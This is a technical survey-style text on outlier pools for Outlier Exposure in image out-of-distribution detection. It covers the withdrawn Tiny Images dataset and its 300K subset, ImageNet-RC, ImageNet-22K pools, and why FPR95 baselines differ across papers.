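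This weakens one of the letter's reasons for the withdrawal, that such data contribute to harmful biases in AI systems, but not the other. The creators also wrote that the images and terms alienate people whom the field is trying to include, and that keeping and circulating the collection causes harm whatever a method does with the labels.

### The 300K Random Images file

The replacement is available from the public code repository for OE. Hendrycks and colleagues present it there as a cleaned, "debiased" subset for those who do not want to use the full collection. They list three groups of images that they removed:

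- images that belong to CIFAR classes
- images that belong to classes in Places or LSUN, the two collections of scenes
- images with "divisive metadata"

The subset is a single file containing an array of pixel values in the format of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. At 3,072 bytes per image, its 300,000 images take up about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 244 for the full collection. The file contains no nouns or other labels. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, part of an open-source library of OOD detection methods, gives every image the placeholder label −1. The code also checks the downloaded file against a stored checksum, which ensures that all users of the library train on the same images. With the full collection, two training runs that each drew 1% of the images at random would have shared only about 1% of those they drew.

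In the repository's description, Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they filtered images by noun, with a classifier or by eye, how many they removed, which terms counted as divisive, or whether anyone checked the result. They also don't specify whether "CIFAR classes" means those of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or both, although both is the natural reading.

The filtering method matters because each one leaves different errors. Filtering by noun would miss trucks that the search labels had filed under "highway" or "cargo". A classifier could find those, but it would miss unusual trucks and wrongly discard some other vehicles. Looking at the images would catch more, though some objects are hard to recognise at 32×32 pixels. The word "metadata" suggests that at least the third filter worked on labels. If so, it removed slurs but not necessarily offensive pictures, and Tiny Images' creators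 had rejected partial cleaning because of that weakness.

The filters are hard to check without labels. An auditor with a copy of the full collection could match the pixels, recover each image's original noun and see which nouns are absent, but the creators have asked everyone to delete their copies. An auditor could instead look at the images, which is far more practical for the subset than for the full collection. At one second each, 300,000 images take about 83 hours. For many purposes, a random sample would be enough. If an auditor found no trucks in a random sample of 3,000 images, then with 95% confidence trucks would make up less than about 0.1% of the file, or 300 images. Contamination at that level would have almost no effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

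### What the filters should change

The original OE experiments removed only CIFAR images from the full collection. PyTorch-OOD's loader for the full pool, which credits the OE repository as the original implementation, excludes these images by position. If a randomly drawn image's position is on a list of CIFAR positions, the loader draws another image, so copies of CIFAR images stored at other positions stay in the pool.

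The subset goes further by removing whole classes. If its filters worked as described, the two pools compare as follows:

| Content | Full pool as used for OE | 300K Random Images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's own images | Removed by position | Removed with their classes |
| Other pictures of CIFAR classes | Present | Removed |
| Scenes in Places and LSUN | Present | Removed |
| Images with offensive labels | Present | Removed |
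| Textures and digits | Present | No stated filter |
| Source and resizing shared with CIFAR | Yes | Yes |

The effects of these differences given here are estimates, not measurements. On CIFAR-10, ID contamination was probably too rare in the full pool for its removal to make much difference. Removing it could help more on CIFAR-100, because five of its classes are people. In the earlier example, pool pictures that could pass for these classes lowered the best confidence on an ID image of a woman to about 0.69. Removing half of those pictures would raise it to about 0.81, and removing nine-tenths would raise it to about 0.95. Even an imperfect filter could therefore noticeably reduce the conflict in training.

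Using one file for both CIFAR datasets also has a drawback. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no classes for people, apples or beavers, so pictures of them would be good outliers for it. The subset leaves them out because they match CIFAR-100 classes. This makes CIFAR-100 a fairer test of the CIFAR-10 classifier, but removes examples that would help in real use, where a camera is likely to record people.

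Removing scenes from the pool should affect results on Places365 and LSUN, where some of the improvement with the full pool may have come from training on similar streets and beaches. A somewhat worse score with the subset could then reflect a fairer test rather than a less effective method. Scores on artificial noise are unlikely to change in this way, because neither pool contains much of it.

Near-OOD results for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images should also change little. OE had barely helped there even with dogs, cats and trucks in the pool, so there was little improvement to lose by removing them.

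The subset's smaller size should matter less than its filters. A fixed set of 50,000 images had worked almost as well as the full pool, and the new subset is six times larger than that set. A training run that once drew 800,000 different images would now use each of the 300,000 images about 2.7 times on average. However, the 50,000 images came from the unfiltered collection, so that result supports using a small pool but doesn't show that this filtered selection is equally good.

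PyTorch-OOD's *Outlier Exposure* example trains a network on CIFAR-10 with the 300,000 images as outliers. The network was pretrained on small ImageNet images, excluding the CIFAR-10 classes. Each pass uses all the images in both sets, so there are six outliers for every ID image. The only OOD test set is a collection of texture photographs. The AUROC is 94.4% and the FPR95 is 30.4% after one pass, compared with 98.7% and 5.2% after ten.

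The final FPR95 is lower than the 12.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for textures with the full pool, but this does not show that the subset is better. The network in the example was pretrained on ImageNet, and its training then used about three million outlier images, counting repeats, instead of roughly 800,000. The result also comes from a single run, in which FPR95 varied considerably, rising from 10.7% after the third pass to 18.5% after the fourth. The example shows that OE can work well with the subset on an easy test set for which the subset has no stated filter.

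Separating the effects of size and filtering would take three pools: the full collection, 300,000 images drawn from it at random, and the filtered 300,000. With all else equal, comparing results from the first two would show the effect of size, and comparing results from the last two would show the effect of filtering. Comparing the subset with YFCC-15M, a much larger collection of Flickr photographs, can't separate these effects because the images also come from a different source.

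### Withdrawn datasets rarely disappear

The request to delete Tiny Images could not be enforced, and copies remained available. In May 2024, the OE repository still linked to a mirror of the full collection. In June 2026, PyTorch-OOD still included a loader for it, with a link to a copy on the Internet Archive. The library includes a warning that the dataset's creators discourage its use, which understates their request that people stop using the dataset and delete it. The loader for the 300K subset has no such warning and can download the file automatically.

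Withdrawn datasets commonly remain in use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers connected with three collections of photographs or video of people. Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, went offline in April 2019. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Much of this use was through derivatives, such as cropped or relabelled versions. In a post titled *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal.

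Peng and colleagues did not study Tiny Images in this way, so these numbers can't be applied to it, but their explanation fits it better. A withdrawal can limit use by making the data unavailable or by making clear that people should no longer use it. The withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did neither well, because copies survived and the creators gave no clear official instruction to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images gave their reasons and a direct instruction to stop, which should have influenced researchers more but could not remove the existing copies.

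*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) found no standard procedure for retiring a dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that retired datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers, and recommends a permanent web page with the original description, the reasons for withdrawal and instructions for what to do next. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls retired collections that continue to circulate "zombie datasets", and warns that they can also survive inside other datasets. Part of Tiny Images survives this way in 300K Random Images, although the subset's makers filtered it and openly name its source.

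### Should researchers keep using the subset?

The strongest practical argument for keeping Tiny Images available is that repeating the 2018 experiments exactly requires the full pool. Liznerski and colleagues gave comparability as their reason for using it after the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues cite another concern, that researchers will be unable to examine a dataset's influence once it has disappeared. Birhane, whose audit led to the withdrawal, writes in *Automating Ambiguity* that the decision to retire Tiny Images "further raises its own sets of questions", and that science can correct itself only if its materials are accessible.

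An archive could preserve the collection for audits without an open download link, giving access to researchers who want to study it and refusing those who only need outliers. New OE experiments have little need for the full pool, given how well a small sample of it worked. The comparability argument for the full pool therefore mainly supports letting researchers repeat some old experiments.

Scores obtained with the subset are not directly comparable with scores from the full pool, because the filters changed the content. The subset is useful as a fixed, manageable pool that later papers can share, as long as they name it precisely. Peng and colleagues could not tell which dataset a paper meant in 42 of the 446 citations they examined, and "Tiny Images" could mean either the full collection or the subset. The name is also easy to confuse with Tiny ImageNet, an unrelated 200-class dataset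 that the OE repository also uses.

The case for retiring the subset begins with the creators' letter, in which they asked researchers to stop using the collection. The quoted passages make no exception for selected or cleaned parts of it. The subset is still part of the collection, and continuing to use it can make the request look optional. Peng and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators make its withdrawn status visible wherever the dataset or its derivatives remain available. The OE repository's description offers the subset as a matter of preference and does not mention the withdrawal.

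If the third filter worked, the subset no longer includes images collected under slurs, but the people in the remaining images still have not consented. If people appeared in the subset as often as in the full collection, they would be in about 69,000 of its images. The true number is probably lower because of the filter for CIFAR classes, but a filter based on nouns would miss many people in images collected under other nouns. Peng and colleagues also point out that cleaning a dataset can change which groups of people remain in it. A description of the filters alone is not enough to assess this effect.

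The consent objection is difficult to apply only to the pool, because CIFAR has the same origin and CIFAR-100 includes 3,000 photographs in its classes of people. CIFAR's hand-checked labels are much less objectionable, but the students who checked them could not consent for the people in the photographs. A researcher who rejects the 300K subset because of its labels can reasonably keep using CIFAR, but one who rejects it for lack of consent would also have to give up CIFAR-100, and would find the same problem in ImageNet and Places.

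## From 2020: papers split between pools, and baseline scores stop matching

After Torralba and colleagues withdrew Tiny Images in June 2020, some researchers kept training with the full collection, some switched to ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32 pixels, and some used the 300K subset. Papers that propose a new method usually report plain OE as a baseline, and on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 ranges from 18.5% to 58.1% across papers. Much of this spread comes from the choice of pool, and the rest comes from differences in the network, the training schedule, the test sets and which of two definitions of FPR95 is used.

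### Three papers and two pools

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, October 2020) still used Tiny Images four months after the withdrawal. Liu and colleagues removed the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done. They fine-tuned a classifier so that its energy, a score computed from all the logits, is low on ID images and high on pool images.

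Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) used two pools in *ATOM*. The default was Tiny Images with CIFAR images removed in the same way, though they note that a small share of ID images may remain. The alternative was a version of ImageNet they call ImageNet-RC. ATOM trains on the pool images that are hard for the detector to recognise as outliers, and on altered copies designed to fool it. NTOM is the same method without the altered copies.

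By 2022 the alternative pool, ImageNet-RC, had become the main one in *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022), which used it for all its main results. POEM also picks pool images near the boundary between ID and OOD, but it randomly varies its estimate of that boundary so that the selection does not narrow too early. Yixuan Li co-wrote all three papers, so even closely connected research changed pools within two years.

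Two later methods, DAL and DOE, are designed to make up for what a pool lacks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes DAL as training on the worst outliers within a set distance of the pool's distribution, and DOE as perturbing the network's features to imitate unfamiliar data. Both methods should therefore help less when the pool already resembles the test sets.

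### Building a pool from downsampled ImageNet

ImageNet-RC starts from a public copy of ImageNet-1K in which every photograph measures 64×64 pixels. The copy has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues add a four-pixel border to each image, cut out a 32×32 square at a random position and mirror some of the squares, so one photograph can supply many different outliers.

They remove no classes, although some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes. They rely on cropping instead. Each square covers only a quarter of the photograph, so they expect that "with high probability" it will not contain an object from the ID classes.

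This is reasonable for a ship on the horizon but less so for an object that fills the frame. A crop covering a quarter of a dog portrait can still show the dog's face. ImageNet-1K includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so dogs make up over a tenth of the pool, about the same share as in CIFAR-10. If they are 12% of the pool and a quarter of their crops could be mistaken for CIFAR-10 dogs, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss would be lowest at a confidence of about 0.88 on an ID dog image. The corresponding estimate for Tiny Images was above 0.997.

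The dogs are useful outliers for CIFAR-100, which has no dog class. CIFAR-100 does have five classes of people, but ImageNet may overlap with them less than Tiny Images does. Prabhu and Birhane's face detectors found people in about 6.5% of ImageNet-1K, while Torralba and colleagues put the share in Tiny Images at 23%. The two figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough.

The border also makes pool images differ from ID images. Training code for CIFAR usually adds the same four-pixel border to ID images before cropping them back to 32×32. Only one of the 81 possible crops avoids the border, so nearly all ID training images have a strip of padding along at least one edge. The same is true of pictures from Tiny Images, but only about 35% of the crops from a 64×64 picture touch the border.

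A network could learn from this that an image without a strip probably comes from the pool. It would then also lose confidence on CIFAR test images, which have no strips. Networks score well with ImageNet-RC, which suggests that they don't rely on this cue much.

### What resizing leaves in an image

Shrinking an image replaces each block of pixels with one pixel, whose value depends on the resizing routine. For example, halving the width of a row of fine stripes with the values 0, 100, 0, 100 can remove the stripes in different ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps every second pixel, which gives 0, 0 or 100, 100 depending on where it starts, while averaging each pair gives 50, 50.

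The same applies to the random noise of a camera sensor. Averaging an eight-by-eight block of 64 pixels cuts independent noise to an eighth. Keeping only one of the 64 leaves the noise at full strength and turns smooth edges into abrupt steps. The resizing routine therefore affects how much neighbouring pixels typically differ. The first layer of a convolutional network can measure this difference by subtracting one pixel from the next, without recognising what the picture shows.

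OE could plausibly reward a network for learning such traces, because the common test sets include two versions of the scene collection LSUN. One consists of 32×32 squares cut from the photographs, and the other of whole photographs shrunk to that size.

Liu and colleagues report results on both versions. Their CIFAR-100 classifier trained with OE on Tiny Images wrongly accepted 21.9% of the cropped scenes and 69.4% of the shrunk ones. A detector that measures distances between features and uses no outlier pool accepted 91.2% of the cropped scenes and 21.2% of the shrunk ones. Switching between cropped and shrunk test images changed both detectors' scores by far more than most new methods do.

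Resizing traces are only one possible explanation. A cropped scene may show only a patch of wall, while a shrunk one shows the whole room. The distance-based detector also did not show this pattern on CIFAR-10, where it accepted 39.2% of the cropped scenes and 42.6% of the shrunk ones.

### Eight scores for the same method

The table gives the FPR95 in percent for plain OE. All runs with Tiny Images exclude the CIFAR images. The threshold correctly identifies 95% of the group given as "Positive".

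| Source | Pool | Network | Training | Test sets | Positive | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tiny Images | Wide ResNet | Fine-tuning | Eight | OOD | 9.50 | 38.50 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tiny Images | All-convolutional | Fine-tuning | Eight | OOD | 14.0 | 43.3 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tiny Images | Wide ResNet | From scratch | Eight | OOD | 6.15 | – |
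| Liu and colleagues | Tiny Images | Wide ResNet | Fine-tuning | Six | ID | 8.53 | 58.10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tiny Images | Wide ResNet | From scratch | Six | ID | 3.03 | 46.14 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tiny Images | DenseNet | From scratch | Six | ID | 3.66 | 49.21 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-RC | DenseNet | From scratch | Six | ID | 9.70 | 18.52 |
| Ming and colleagues | ImageNet-RC | DenseNet | From scratch | Six | ID | 9.66 | 19.54 |

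The six test sets are SVHN digits, textures, Places365, two versions of LSUN, and iSUN, which is another collection of scenes. The 2018 paper's eight sets include three kinds of artificial images and the other CIFAR dataset, none of which are in the six-set averages. Wang and colleagues use the same six sets with a third type of network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 passes over CIFAR-10. They describe OE's results as nearly saturated. Their main measure is AUROC, so their figures aren't comparable with these.

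The two rows for fine-tuned Wide Residual Networks (Wide ResNets) show how far scores can drift apart while the pool stays the same. Liu and colleagues adopted the training settings of Hendrycks and colleagues, and before fine-tuning both CIFAR-10 classifiers had an error rate of 5.16%. Yet the CIFAR-100 baseline rose from 38.5% to 58.1%. Three test sets appear in both papers:

| CIFAR-100 with OE | FPR95, 2018 paper | FPR95, Liu and colleagues | AUROC, 2018 paper | AUROC, Liu and colleagues |
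|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 54.4 | 61.1 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| SVHN | 42.9 | 65.9 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Places365 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

The two papers' AUROC figures agree to within 0.7 points, and AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, so the detectors are practically equally good. The FPR95 figures differ by 7 to 23 points, and the obvious cause is the change of positive class. The choice of test sets widens the gap further. The 2018 paper's mean FPR95 is 49.0% on the three shared sets but 38.5% over all eight, which include the artificial images.

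The training schedule also affects the score. In the 2018 paper, training from scratch instead of fine-tuning cut the CIFAR-10 FPR95 by a third, from 9.50% to 6.15%, with the same pool. However, the appendix also lists these two numbers as calibration errors, which measure something else, so one pair may be a copying mistake. The main results confirm that 9.50% is an FPR95, but they can't be used to check the 6.15%.

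The other papers show the same pattern. Using Tiny Images, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet that scored 8.53% on CIFAR-10, while Chen and colleagues trained one from scratch that scored 3.03%. Training from scratch takes 100 passes instead of ten, and both papers use two pool images for each ID image, so the network trains on about ten million pool images instead of one million.

Scores vary even without an outlier pool. In the 2018 paper, three ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, all Wide ResNets, have FPR95 values of 34.9%, 32.3% and 49.3% when scored by MSP. For the second and third, Hendrycks and colleagues used wider networks and training code published with two other methods.

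### From 58.1% to 19.5% on CIFAR-100

A reader who compares Liu and colleagues with Ming and colleagues will find that plain OE improved from 58.1% to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and got slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Both papers count ID images as positive and name the same six test sets. They differ in the following ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Ming and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Tiny Images without CIFAR images | ImageNet-RC |
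| Network | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-101 |
| Training | Ten passes of fine-tuning | 100 passes from scratch |
| ID and pool images per step | 128 and 256 | 64 and 64 |
| Pool images seen, with repeats | About 1 million | About 5 million |
| Training runs | One | Five |
| MSP without OE, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 51.04 / 80.41 | 58.98 / 80.30 |
| Plain OE, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 8.53 / 58.10 | 9.66 / 19.54 |

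The two papers alone can't show which difference matters. The runs by Chen and colleagues fill the gap, because they use the same six test sets and change the pool while keeping the DenseNet and its training schedule. Going from one paper to the other through these runs splits the difference into four steps, in percentage points of FPR95:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet: fine-tuning to training from scratch | −5.5 | −12.0 |
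| Wide ResNet to DenseNet | +0.6 | +3.1 |
| Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC | +6.0 | −30.7 |
| Chen and colleagues to Ming and colleagues | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | +1.1 | −38.6 |

On CIFAR-100, about four-fifths of the improvement is associated with the pool, and the rest comes from other parts of the set-up, mainly the longer training. On CIFAR-10, the two papers report similar scores because a gain of about five points from the rest of the set-up nearly cancels a loss of six points from the pool.

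These shares are estimates. Chen and colleagues trained each network only once, and changing the pool might affect a fine-tuned Wide ResNet differently. The first step also includes any other differences between the two papers' Wide ResNets. The number of pool images per training step probably matters little. When Ming and colleagues gave the energy method three times as many random outliers, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 19.25% to 19.19%.

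Resizing traces may partly explain why ImageNet-RC works so much better for CIFAR-100, since Liu and colleagues had their worst results on the shrunk LSUN scenes (69.4%) and iSUN (72.4%). But even perfect detection on both sets, with the other four unchanged, would lower the mean only from 58.1% to 34.5%. At least 15 points of the improvement must therefore come from digits, textures, Places365 or the cropped scenes. Traces may also have helped on Places365 and the texture collection, since their photographs had to be reduced to 32×32 pixels too.

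ID contamination would explain why the effect changes direction. Dogs in ImageNet-RC overlap with one class of CIFAR-10, and people in Tiny Images overlap with five classes of CIFAR-100. The threshold must accept 95% of ID images, so one class that makes up a tenth of them can lower it, so that more outliers pass.

The settings that Chen and colleagues chose for ATOM support only half of this explanation. In each pass, ATOM ranks 400,000 random pool images by difficulty and trains on 100,000 of them. With Tiny Images and CIFAR-100, the best setting skipped the hardest half. It gave an FPR95 of 35.0% on held-out images from the same collection, compared with 44.9% for training on the hardest images, as expected if many of those showed ID classes. With ImageNet-RC, however, training on the hardest images worked best for both CIFAR datasets. If the dogs in ImageNet-RC were a serious problem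 for CIFAR-10, skipping the hardest images should have helped.

### Copied and rerun baselines

Researchers can report an old score for a competing method or retrain the method on their own pool. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OE and their energy method on the same data with the same learning rate and batch size. Ming and colleagues used the same network, pool and training schedule for all the methods that learn from outliers. The OE scores in both papers are from reruns.

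Copying the energy method's original scores would have exaggerated POEM's advantage over it on CIFAR-100 and understated it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the energy method's original FPR95, obtained with Tiny Images, was 47.55%, 32 points above POEM's 15.14%. In the rerun on ImageNet-RC it was 19.25%, which reduced the gap to 4.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the energy method's FPR95 was 3.32% originally and 4.62% in the rerun, compared with 2.54% for POEM.

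A table of new results can also contain old numbers. For their comparison on ImageNet-RC, Chen and colleagues retrained OE and most of the other methods. The rows for MSP and other detectors that don't train on a pool are the same as in the comparison on Tiny Images, as expected. But the row for ROWL is also the same, even though ROWL learns an extra "background" class from pool images, and the caption doesn't list it among the methods that used ImageNet-RC. Its FPR95 of 93.35% on CIFAR-100 therefore almost certainly comes from training with Tiny Images.

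Rerunning a baseline does not make the comparison perfectly even. Ming and colleagues ran the energy method with its default settings, which its inventors had tuned with Tiny Images as the pool. Chen and colleagues kept the old settings when they changed the pool, except for ATOM's difficulty level, for which they report a new best value.

The size of one method's advantage over another often depends on the outlier pool, even when both train on the same one. With Tiny Images and CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues found that the energy method beat plain OE by 10.6 points. With ImageNet-RC, Ming and colleagues found a difference of 0.3 points, though they also used a different network and training schedule.

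Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner example. They compared ATOM with ACET, another method that trains on altered outliers, on OOD images with tiny pixel changes designed to fool the detector. With CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images, ATOM had an FPR95 of 20.6% and ACET 74.5%, an advantage of 53.9 points for ATOM. With ImageNet-RC, the figures were 7.5% and 17.1%, an advantage of only 9.6 points.

Comparisons between papers are safest when the pool, network, training length, test sets and positive class all match. They all match in the DenseNet results that Chen and colleagues and Ming and colleagues report with ImageNet-RC as the pool. Both papers include three of the same methods: plain OE, SOFL (which learns extra outputs for outliers) and CCU (which guarantees low confidence far from the training data). Each method's scores differ by at most 1.7 points between the two papers on either CIFAR dataset.

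The MSP scores agree less well, although MSP uses no outlier pool. Both papers report 94.39% accuracy for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but one reports an FPR95 of 50.5% and the other 59.0%. This 8.5-point gap is larger than the six-point difference between pools for plain OE on CIFAR-10. Something outside the listed settings must differ, perhaps the trained networks or the preparation of the test images.

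Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little, which matters when judging POEM's lead over earlier outlier selection methods. Ming and colleagues compared POEM with NTOM, which reached 19.96% on CIFAR-100, and left out ATOM because NTOM and ATOM perform about equally on unaltered images. But ATOM scored 15.49% in the earlier paper, with the same pool and type of network. POEM scored 15.14% with a standard deviation of 1.16 points, so it has no measurable lead over that result on CIFAR-100.

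## Pools for full-size images: ImageNet-21K, Places, YFCC and Open Images

Tiny Images, ImageNet-RC and the 300K subset contain 32×32 images, which suit CIFAR but little else. Classifiers of ordinary photographs usually take 224×224 inputs. Enlarging a 32×32 image to that size turns each pixel into a 7×7 patch. Interpolation can smooth the patches but can't restore hair, lettering or the edges of leaves. A network could then learn to detect outliers by their blur, and it would accept any sharp photograph of an unknown object as ID. Shrinking the ID images instead would prevent this, but it would also remove the detail that a classifier needs to tell a hundred breeds of dog apart.

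### ImageNet-22K as the pool in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their pool for larger images, ImageNet-22K without the ImageNet-1K images, on two classifiers. The first was a Wide ResNet for Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. They fine-tuned it with OE for ten passes. The second was a ResNet-18 already trained on Places365, which has 1,803,460 large photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They fine-tuned it for five passes, with 512 pool images in each training step.

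The table gives the FPR95 in percent, with OOD images as the positive class.

| OOD test set | Tiny ImageNet, MSP alone | Tiny ImageNet, with OE | Places365, MSP alone | Places365, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 51.7 | 49.0 | 60.4 | 13.5 |
| Blobs | 79.4 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 0.1 |
| Icons | – | – | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 76.4 | 4.8 | 84.1 | 49.9 |
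| SVHN | 52.3 | 0.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Places365 | 63.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| LSUN | 67.0 | 0.4 | – | – |
| ImageNet-1K | 67.3 | 11.6 | 86.3 | 65.3 |
| Places69 | – | – | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Mean | 66.3 | 14.0 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

The ImageNet-1K row covers only the 800 classes outside Tiny ImageNet for the first classifier and all 1,000 classes for the second. Places69 contains 69 kinds of scene that are not in Places365.

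On average these gains are larger than the gain on CIFAR-100, but they arose differently in the two classifiers. For Tiny ImageNet, noise is almost the only difficulty left after outlier exposure. On the test sets other than noise and blobs, outlier exposure lowers the mean FPR95 from 65.3% to 3.5%. Much of the difficulty with noise comes from the MSP score. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same networks by the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the mean FPR95 fell from 14.0% to 7.5%.

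For Places365, the artificial images and icons inflate the average improvement. On the four photographic test sets, the mean FPR95 falls only from 69.4% to 50.7%. On Places69 it does not fall at all, though the AUROC rises slightly, from 61.5% to 63.1%. A pool made mostly of object images can teach a network to tell objects from scenes, but this does not help when the outlier is a new kind of scene.

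The pool may also have hurt this classifier's performance by including scenes from its own classes. Removing ImageNet-1K takes out only some of the Places365 classes, such as barns, libraries and volcanoes, and leaves ImageNet-22K's categories for kitchens, bedrooms and other places. Photos of objects can show Places365 scenes too, such as an airfield behind an airliner on a runway. Such photos would also limit how well any scene classifier could score on ImageNet-1K as a test set.

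### Could the cropping explain the Tiny ImageNet results?

An FPR95 of 0.4% on photographs of scenes is low enough to suggest that the network may have learned a shortcut. Each Tiny ImageNet photograph is cropped around its object using a hand-drawn bounding box. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how they cropped the pool, and most ImageNet-22K images have no bounding box. If they used whole photographs or central crops, the network could have learned to treat any picture with a small or off-centre object as an outlier. It would then flag nearly every photograph in Places365 and LSUN.

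The 800 other ImageNet classes provide a partial check, because Hendrycks and colleagues also cropped these test images by bounding box where one was available. FPR95 still fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. If half of these images had no box, the detector must have caught at least 90% of the cropped half to catch 95% of the whole set. Framing therefore can't be the only thing it learned, though it may account for the difference between 11.6% and 0.4%.

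A cue from file compression is harder to rule out. Tiny ImageNet comes as 64×64 JPEG files, so its images were compressed after being shrunk. If Hendrycks and colleagues shrank the pool and the test photographs without compressing them again, compression artifacts would separate the ID images from everything else, including the 800 classes.

Both suspicions can be tested. A researcher could take the original ImageNet photographs from which Tiny ImageNet's test images were made, prepare them the same way as the pool, and check whether the OE classifier still accepts them. The OE repository includes code for the Tiny ImageNet experiments, but not for Places365.

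Shared categories also help explain the 11.6%. The pool excluded images of the 800 test classes but kept images of closely related WordNet classes. Liznerski and colleagues' benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes has the same weakness because it reuses this pool.

### The reported failure on ImageNet-1K

The 2018 paper has no results for a classifier of all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that they left OE out of their comparison because the OE researchers "were unable to get their technique to work" on ImageNet-1K with 224×224 images. Dan Hendrycks led both papers, so this is a first-hand report, but it is only one sentence long. It omits the pool, the weight $\lambda$, the length of training, and whether detection failed to improve or accuracy collapsed.

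The Places365 result is evidence that image size was not the obstacle, even though the sentence contrasts 224×224 images with the 64×64 images of Tiny ImageNet. OE more than halved the mean FPR95 of the Places365 classifier, which also worked on large photographs. The number of classes and their closeness to the pool are more likely causes. ImageNet-1K includes many of the most common animals and objects in ImageNet-22K, so removing its classes leaves a pool with many closely related ones. OE had already failed on closely related classes at 32×32, when the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on the dogs and trucks of CIFAR-10. Wang, Vaze and Han later trained with OE on ImageNet-1K, using Places and YFCC-15M as pools.

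### How many "outliers" show a known class

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured ID contamination in twelve OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from any of the 1,000 classes, including objects in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

| Test set | Source | Images showing an ID class (%) |
|---|---|---|
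| Places | 50 scene categories from Places365 | 59.5 |
| Species | iNaturalist, a site for wildlife observations | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6 |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1 |
| 360 open-set classes | An earlier edition of the ImageNet challenge | 26.9 |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2 |
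| Textures, four categories removed | 43 kinds of pattern | 20.0 |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

The 50 categories in the Places test set were chosen because they were believed to be absent from ImageNet-1K, but more than half of the images still show an ImageNet-1K class. Photographs of the ocean usually include a seashore, and "underwater" pictures include coral reefs and scuba divers, all of which are ImageNet-1K classes.

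Removing the ID images greatly improved the detectors' scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared results on each sample before and after the removal, using a vision transformer (ViT), a strong modern classifier. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for a distance-based detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The distance-based detector gained more both times, so its lead over MSP had looked too small on the contaminated samples.

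The audit covers test sets, but researchers build outlier pools from the same sources in the same way, by comparing category names. The most useful figure for OE is the 32.1% for ImageNet-1K-OOD. That dataset consists of 1,000 categories drawn at random from ImageNet-21K, excluding those in ImageNet-1K, and a pool of ImageNet-21K minus ImageNet-1K is built by nearly the same rule. About a third of the images in such a pool therefore probably contain an ID class. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* uses $\pi$ for the share of clean outliers in a pool, which here would be roughly 0.68.

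What this does to training depends on how finely the classes divide the ID data. Suppose that a class makes up a share $p$ of the ID data, that lookalikes of it make up a share $q$ of the pool, and that the network cannot tell the two apart. The loss is then lowest when the network gives the class a probability of

$$\frac{p + \lambda q/k}{p + \lambda q}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, lookalikes that make up one in a thousand pool images have little effect on CIFAR-10, as the earlier example with trucks showed. An ImageNet-1K class makes up a thousandth of the ID data, compared with a tenth for a CIFAR-10 class, so the same share of lookalikes lowers the value to 0.67.

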